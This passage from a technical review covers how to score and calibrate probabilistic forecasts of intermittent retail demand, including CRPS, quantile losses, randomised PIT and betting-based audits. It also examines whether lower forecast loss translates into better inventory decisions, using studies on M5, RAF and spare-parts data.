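Scoring forecasts one step at a time requires no simulation. In a six-month test, Snyder and colleagues update the model's mean after every month and multiply the probabilities that the model gave to each month's demand. The logarithm of the product is the log score of the whole path, so it also tests how well the model learns from recent sales.

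If samples are all there is, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is a fallback. It needs only the sample mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2+2\log\sigma$$

Its expected value for the example item is 1.18 under the true distribution and 2.08 under the Poisson, so it separates the two. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on the mean and the spread. It also fails when every sampled count is the same, as often happens with very slow sellers.

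### Two quantiles or the whole distribution

Researchers on intermittent demand disagree about whether to score the whole forecast distribution or specific quantiles. As Wang and colleagues summarise the dispute, Boylan and Syntetos argued in 2006 that scoring the whole distribution can mislead and that upper quantiles suit inventory work better. Kolassa replied in 2016 that a single quantile may not be enough.

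The example item shows why the worry about whole-distribution scores is justified. A third forecast could give the correct 80.3% chance of zero demand and put the remaining 19.7% on one unit, ruling out sales of more than one unit in a day.

| Forecast | P50 loss | P90 loss | CRPS | 0.99 quantile | Loss at level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.350 | 5 | 0.139 |
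| Never more than one unit | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.361 | 1 | 0.417 |
| Poisson, mean 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.525 | 0.371 | 2 | 0.257 |

The CRPS ranks the capped forecast above the Poisson because most of the score measures how well a forecast predicts days without sales, which the capped forecast gets right. This ranking is wrong for a planner who wants to run out on only one day in a hundred, because the capped forecast's loss at level 0.99 is 62% higher than the Poisson's.

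But all of these forecasts get the same P50 and P90 losses. These losses take little computation and have a clear meaning, because each corresponds to a decision with a known ratio of costs. This advantage lasts only while that ratio is right, and it may not be if a firm raises its service target or sells products with very different margins. In *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning*, Wick, Kerzel and colleagues (2020) argue on these grounds for forecasting full distributions, which let a retailer see how stock-outs and waste would change at other quantiles.

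One compromise is to weight the CRPS. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses a threshold-weighted version, which multiplies each term by a weight that depends on $k$. The score remains proper because the weight doesn't depend on the demand that occurred. For the example item, counting only the terms from $k$ = 3 upwards focuses the score on large demands. Separating the true distribution from the Poisson then takes about 680 days instead of 74, because large demands are rare and restricting the score to them discards most of the data.

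Adding a higher quantile works better here. The Poisson's loss at level 0.99 is 85% above the true distribution's, and about 220 days are enough to distinguish the two. If a firm knows its target level, it should choose between models by the loss at that level and use the CRPS or log score to check the rest of the distribution. If the forecasts will serve many purposes, starting with a whole-distribution score makes more sense.

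### Why a correct P90 rarely covers exactly 90%

Scores rank models but don't show whether the best model's probabilities are right. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and the usual check is coverage, the share of demands at or below a forecast quantile. A correct P90 covers 90% of demands when demand is continuous, but usually more when demand is a count, because the quantile is then the first whole number at which the cumulative probability $F(k)$ reaches 0.9.

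The example item's P90 of 1 covers 91.0% of days, and the Poisson product's P90 covers 93.8%. The excess over the nominal level is larger at lower quantile levels. The item's median of 0 covers 80.3% of days, which is not a fault in the forecast. A planner could not correct this coverage by lowering the median, because it is already 0. Snyder and colleagues cited this excess coverage as a reason to work with whole distributions instead of intervals.

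Software can make this more confusing. Bosse's manual defines coverage as the share of demands smaller than the quantile, leaving out demands equal to it. By that definition, the item's correct P90 covers only 80.3%. The right test uses both shares. A forecast $q$ is a correct quantile at level ρ if

$$P(Y<q)\le\rho\le P(Y\le q)$$

For the item's P90, the two probabilities are 0.803 and 0.910, and 0.9 lies between them. Averaged over a catalogue, the two observed shares should also fall on either side of 0.9, apart from sampling noise.

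### The randomised PIT

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once. It replaces each demand $y$ with $F(y)$, the forecast probability of demand that low or lower. If demand is continuous and the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With counts, the values cluster because every day without demand gives the same value, 0.803 for the example item.

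The remedy is to draw a random number for each day, uniformly between $F(y-1)$ and $F(y)$, with $F(-1) = 0$. For the example item, a day with no sales gives a number between 0 and 0.803, a day with one sale gives a number between 0.803 and 0.910, and so on. If the forecast is right, 80.3% of the numbers fall in the first interval and 10.7% in the second, and the whole set is uniform between 0 and 1.

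The next table shows what happens when the forecast is the Poisson but demand follows the example item.

| Demand | Interval under the Poisson | Share of values expected | Share of values observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.670 | 67.0% | 80.3% |
| 1 | 0.670 to 0.938 | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.938 to 0.992 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 or more | 0.992 to 1 | 0.8% | 4.7% |

Large demands occur six times as often as the forecast implies. A histogram with ten bars of equal width would hide this, because the top bar would contain 10.6% of the values, close to the expected 10%. The histogram would instead show a dip between 0.7 and 0.9. The problem is clear above 0.99, where 4.9% of the values fall instead of the expected 1%. Wick and colleagues recommend extra checks between levels 0.95 and 0.99 when rare events matter.

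They also describe how to read the histogram's shape. Too many values at both ends mean the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope indicates that the mean is wrong. The randomisation adds some noise, so a second run gives a slightly different histogram. In *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) proposed a version without random draws, which spreads each observation evenly over its interval.

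A poor forecast can still produce a uniform PIT histogram. If demand for a product doubles every Saturday, a forecaster who issues its long-run distribution every day will pass the check, because the errors on Saturdays offset those on other days. Wick and colleagues therefore repeat the check within groups, such as one store or one weekday. Proper scores are useful alongside the PIT because they also reward a forecast for distinguishing busy days from quiet ones.

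### Results from two retailers

Kolassa applied the randomised PIT to daily sales from two European retailers, with 1,000 series from each and forecasts up to 100 days ahead. He compared three methods in detail:

- For each weekday, the first method used the distribution of past sales on that weekday.
- A Poisson regression used the day of the week, price, trend and Christmas.
- A negative binomial regression used the same inputs.

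In *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, Kolassa (2016) compared models using proper scoring rules and tested their PIT values for uniformity, both pooled and series by series. The Poisson regression was clearly the worst because it couldn't produce enough spread. The simple weekday distributions did about as well as the negative binomial regression, so the choice of distribution mattered more than the extra inputs. All the methods gave too little probability to high sales. This is the most worrying result for stock planning, and a P50 loss would not have revealed it.

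### An audit that allows for lumps of probability

The PIT needs the whole forecast distribution, but many current models output only quantiles. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the forecast quantile and the demand. A firm can check the test every day without raising the rate of false alarms.

The test is a betting game. An auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets each day on whether demand will be at or below the forecast quantile. With a stake λ, chosen before the demand is known, the day multiplies the auditor's wealth by

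$$1+\lambda\,\bigl(\mathbf 1\{y\le q\}-\rho\bigr)$$

If coverage is exactly ρ, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor whose wealth reaches 20 at any point can therefore reject the forecasts at the 5% level.

Exact coverage is the wrong standard for counts because a test for it can quickly reject a perfect forecast. Suppose the auditor bets on the example item's correct median of 0 with λ = 0.5 every day. Wealth grows by 25% on each day without demand and falls by 25% on each day with a sale. Since 80% of days have no demand, wealth typically reaches the rejection threshold of 20 in about 25 days.

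Antonov and colleagues solve this with two separate accounts, each starting at 1 and with stakes that can't be negative. Their daily gains per unit staked are

$$\mathbf 1\{y<q\}-\rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho-\mathbf 1\{y\le q\}$$

The first account profits if the quantile is too high and the second if it is too low. If the quantile is correct, neither account has a positive expected gain, even when much of the probability is exactly at $q$. The auditor rejects the quantile when the average of the two accounts reaches 20. The item's correct P90 of 1 gives the accounts expected losses of 0.097 and 0.010, so the auditor is unlikely to reject it. A wrong P90 of 0 gives the second account an expected gain of 0.097. With a stake of 0.5, the average would typically reach 20 after about 115 days.

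The method was tested on 1,000 simulated negative binomial series of 1,460 days each, with correct forecast quantiles at 99 levels. On low counts, the exact-coverage test rejected correct forecasts too often, while the two-account version kept false alarms within the limit on both low and high counts.

The method checks one level at a time, so at level 0.9 it can't distinguish the Poisson from the true distribution of the example item. A firm that cares about larger demands has to audit a higher quantile too.

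The auditor can also let the stakes depend on known facts such as promotions, which catches errors that cancel out over all days. On daily sales from 1,115 Rossmann stores, audits that used promotions or Saturdays rejected Chronos-2's quantiles far more often than audits that ignored them. Those sales are large counts, and Antonov and colleagues used the simpler exact-coverage test on them. They tried the two-account version only on simulated demand with correct forecasts, so we don't yet know how well it catches a real model's errors on slow sellers.

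## Whether a lower loss means better stock decisions

Firms forecast demand largely to decide how much to stock. A model with a lower P90 loss lowers the cost of those decisions, though not necessarily at the same level of service, when the order covers a single period, each unit short costs nine times as much as each unit left over, and the firm orders exactly the P90 forecast. If those unit costs are \$9 and \$1, the total cost is five times the total P90 loss, so a 10% lower loss reduces the cost by exactly 10%.

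The part about service can fail even then. In the ten-day run scored earlier, demand was one unit on one day, three on another and zero on the other eight. Suppose model A's P90 forecast is 0 every day and model B's is 4 every day.

| Ten-day result | Model A (orders 0) | Model B (orders 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average P90 loss | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Units short | 4 | 0 |
| Units left over, summed over days | 0 | 36 |
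| Cost if a unit short costs \$4 | \$16 | \$36 |
| Cost if a unit short costs \$9 | \$36 | \$36 |
| Cost if a unit short costs \$19 | \$76 | \$36 |

Models A and B have the same P90 loss, but model A forecasts so low that customers never find the product in stock, while model B forecasts high enough that they always do. Both have a higher loss than a constant forecast of 1, which scores 0.52. Stocking to either model costs the same only if a missing unit costs nine times as much as an unsold one.

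### What breaks the link in practice

The newsvendor ratio, and so the right quantile level, depends on what happens to unsold goods. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (Garza Ramírez, 2021) defines the cost of being one unit short as the lost margin plus any extra cost of turning a customer away, and the cost of a leftover unit as its purchase cost minus whatever the shop recovers. Suppose the example item sells for \$10 and costs \$6, and turning a customer away costs nothing extra. If leftovers are worthless the next day, the level is 0.4 and the shop should stock none. If a discounter pays \$5.50 for each leftover, the level is 0.89 and the shop should stock one. If the item keeps indefinitely and storage costs two cents a day, the level is 0.995 and the shop should stock seven. Goods that last a few days have no fixed ratio, because the cost of a leftover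 depends on whether it sells before it spoils.

If deliveries arrive overnight and the shop tops up to the forecast each morning, the surpluses and shortages are the same as in the one-period case, even though unsold stock carries over. The equality fails when the forecast drops below the stock already on the shelf. For example, a shop that stocked five units for a promotion and sold none still has five the next day. If that day's forecast is 1 and nobody buys, the P90 loss includes one surplus unit, but the shop pays to store five.

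Minimum orders can make a better forecast irrelevant. Suppose the example item spoils overnight and comes only in packs of four, so the shop can order zero or four. At \$9 per unit short and \$1 per unit left over, the expected daily cost is \$3.99 for ordering four and \$3.60 for ordering none. The shop should order none, although the item's P90 is 1. A pack of three would be worth ordering, because its expected daily cost is \$3.25.

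Lead times cause the largest difficulty, because correct daily forecasts don't guarantee a correct lead-time total. The variant item needs 17 units for a fortnight because its sales rate stays fixed throughout. If a planner stocked 11, the chance of running short would be 15% instead of 10%. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the common shortcut of multiplying the variance of one-period errors by the number of periods. For the variant item this gives 16.8, but the true variance of the fortnight's total is 162.4. The review recommends measuring errors over the whole lead time instead.

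*Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) presents a method that allows for such dependence and reports that it reduced stock by an average of 185 units per product, with no statistically significant fall in the fill rate (the share of demand met from stock). The share of weeks without a stock-out was 0.83 percentage points lower, so service may have been slightly worse.

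The quantile loss on the total still matches the cost of holding and running out of stock if customers wait for late goods. The match is only approximate when they go elsewhere, because a sale lost early in the fortnight leaves a unit for a later customer.

### Combined forecasts on M5 and RAF

Wang and colleagues compared forecast scores with stock costs on 28,903 M5 product-store series. They produced forecasts from nine methods, combined them in several ways, and scored the results on the last 28 days. In the table, costs are per unit sold, and each ratio is the cost of a unit of lost sales to the cost of a unit left over.

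| Method | Log score (lower is better) | Cost at 4:1 | Cost at 9:1 | Cost at 19:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the nine | 1.706 | 1.522 | 2.168 | 2.863 |
| Weights fitted to the log score | 1.787 | 1.534 | 2.178 | 2.860 |
| Weights fitted to a log score for high demand | 1.790 | 1.675 | 2.464 | 3.266 |
| Weights fitted to each stock cost | 1.891 to 2.209 | 1.517 | 2.146 | 2.826 |
| WSS (resampled past demand) | 2.961 | 1.765 | 2.505 | 3.315 |
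| Poisson with a changing mean | 7.434 | 1.551 | 2.260 | 3.112 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.395 | 1.556 | 2.174 | 2.891 |

The simple average has the best log score, but the combination with weights fitted to cost saves slightly more money. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between forecasting and inventory performance. The trade-off is small for these two combinations, since their costs differ by only 1% at a ratio of nine to one.

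The conflict is much sharper among the single methods. WSS has the best log score of the nine and the highest costs, while exponential smoothing has the second-worst log score and the lowest cost at two of the three ratios. Part of this is probably an artefact of how Wang and colleagues built each distribution. They used 99 quantiles, which leaves no probability above the highest one. A demand beyond it would have an infinite log score, so they presumably substituted some small probability. Averaging the nine methods reduces the problem, because the average gives a count positive probability if any one method does.

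The simulated costs are also more closely tied to the forecast scores than they appear. The simulation treats each day separately, with stock equal to the forecast quantile and no lead time or carry-over. At a cost ratio of nine to one, the simulated cost is therefore five times the weighted P90 loss, which is the P90 loss divided by total sales. The simple average's cost of 2.168 thus equals a weighted P90 loss of 0.434 multiplied by five. The study shows that the log score and the quantile loss can disagree, but it can't show whether a lower P90 loss saves money under a realistic stock policy.

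Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, trained a model to choose how to weight the forecasts of several methods for each product. One version used nine features of the sales history, such as the share of zeros at its end. Another used the differences between those forecasts. On M5, the second version's quantile losses were 9% to 15% below those of the best single method at levels 0.75, 0.835, 0.975 and 0.995. On the RAF aircraft parts, neither version beat the best single method by more than about 2% at any of these levels.

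Li and colleagues didn't measure stock results, although their subtitle mentions inventory implications. Their conclusion explains that neither data set includes a restocking policy. Their four losses correspond to one-period costs at ratios of 3, 5, 39 and 199 to one. The M5 gains would be real savings for a shop that restocked daily and had one of those ratios. For aircraft parts with long lead times, the monthly losses are a much weaker guide to savings.

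### Studies that simulated stock

Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, used M5 data to study holding, ordering and lost-sales costs. They caution that the link between forecast accuracy and inventory performance may often be weak and depends on the products, the stock policy and the costs involved. Most other simulations also compare stock results with point accuracy instead of P90 loss, so they test only indirectly whether a lower P90 loss leads to better stock decisions.

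Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven models on one M5 food department in California. The simulated shop ordered each model's point forecast every day. With a cost of 1 for each unit left over, the average daily costs of the two best models were:

| Model | RMSE | Share of demand met | Cost, unit short = 2 | Cost, unit short = 5 | Cost, unit short = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
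| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 2.207 | 62.0% | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN (a convolutional network) | 2.260 | 63.2% | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |

The published costs imply that the two models cost the same when a unit short costs 3.5 times as much as a unit left over. Above that ratio, the less accurate model is cheaper because it leaves less demand unmet. But a shop with a ratio of ten would order roughly the 0.91 quantile, not a point forecast that covers 63% of demand. The comparison therefore favors a model that forecasts slightly too much, when the fault is in the ordering rule.

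Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, simulated an inventory of truck parts in 48 scenarios, with lead times and charges for holding, ordering, rush deliveries and poor service. XGBoost had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.43 and a total cost of 820,000. Croston's method had a higher MAE (0.52) but a lower total cost (740,000). A random forest had the same MAE as XGBoost but a total cost of 750,000. The researchers had tuned every model to minimise MAE, which favours low forecasts when demand is mostly zero.

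The ordering rule in that simulator assumes normally distributed demand, so a model's own P90 never affects the order. The accuracy of such a rule can depend on the level. For the example item's fortnight total, the normal formula gives the correct 11 units at level 0.9, but at level 0.99 it gives 16 instead of 19.

*Accuracy Is Not Service* reports a larger test, which ran forecasts from 38 methods through one policy for 3,828 spare parts with a six-month lead time. Service was the share of 20,330 real orders for which every requested part was in stock. Methods with better MASE ranks tended to have worse service, with a rank correlation of −0.555. On a simpler measure of service for individual parts, the correlation was −0.58 on the same company's data, −0.17 on RAF and +0.36 on a sample of M5, where zeros were less common.

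Much of the extra service came from holding more stock, as the results for six methods show.

| Method | MASE | Orders filled completely | Stock relative to a naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| TSB | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Moirai | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |

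Comparing methods with similar service is more useful than the correlation. The weighted moving average had the best MASE of all 38 methods, but it needed 78% more stock than Chronos-Bolt-small to fill about the same share of orders. TSB was more accurate than Moirai and also filled more orders with less stock. Accuracy therefore did not reliably indicate which method led to better stock decisions.

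The negative correlation also depended on giving every method the same safety factor, the multiplier that sets the safety margin. When each method used the factor that minimised its own costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. But even with the largest factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders, compared with 97% to 98% for the methods that forecast too much.

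The results are more favourable when the forecasts are quantiles and the policy uses them. Ye and colleagues simulated 200 products with random costs for shortages and surpluses. An optimiser chose a quantile for each product, subject to a limit on total stock. Their method had a CRPS of 0.086 on artificial data, compared with 0.092 for the next best. In the stock simulation, with surplus stock at 25% of sales, their method also had fewer products sell out, 23% compared with 25% for the runner-up.

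### Choosing a test for a real stock decision

The easiest way to improve on the P90 loss is to match the quantile level to the firm's own cost ratio, which requires only an estimate of that ratio and another run of the scoring code. In the results from Wang and colleagues, the Poisson method has the lowest cost of the nine single methods at a ratio of four to one, but ranks third at nine to one and fifth at nineteen to one, so the choice of level can change the ranking. Firms rarely know the cost of a missed sale precisely, but they can score the models at both ends of a plausible range and check whether the same one ranks first. This test still ignores lead times.

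If orders take time to arrive, it is better to score forecasts of total demand over the lead time. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) evaluates quantile forecasts of cumulative demand by their calibration and by their total quantile loss relative to total demand. This test needs trajectories or direct quantiles of the total, and it produces fewer scores to average. It also doesn't account for pack sizes or stock already on the shelf.

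A simulation can include all of these. Each simulated period has four steps:

1. Add any delivery that is due to the stock on hand.
2. Meet demand from stock, and record units short and units left over.
3. Update the forecast using only the sales that the firm would have seen.
4. Place an order under the firm's actual rules, including its lead time and minimum quantity.

The third step matters because a low forecast can start the downward spiral that Salinas and colleagues warn about. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (2024) demonstrates this spiral in a simulation on an M5 series. Scoring both models on one fixed demand history would miss this feedback.

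Simulation takes the most work, and its result depends on the assumed costs. Marik and colleagues would have recommended the LSTM if they had tested only a shortage cost of 2, and the temporal CNN if they had tested only a shortage cost of 5. A simulation also tests the forecast and the ordering rule together, so a good forecast can produce poor results if the ordering rule is poor.

Exchange curves, which the 2020 review describes, let a planner compare models without assuming a shortage cost. The planner repeats the simulation at several service targets and plots the service achieved against the cost of holding stock. A model with a lower holding cost at every level of service is the better choice under the simulated policy. If two curves cross, the choice depends on how much service the firm wants. The result still depends on the assumed lead times and on a demand history that may omit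 lost sales.

A field trial removes most of these assumptions but puts real stock at risk. Ye and colleagues ran one at Meituan, randomly assigning products to their model or the existing system for seven days. Their model reduced surplus stock by 8% with the same share of products selling out. They don't report either system's forecast loss during the trial, so we can't tell how large a reduction in loss produced this result.
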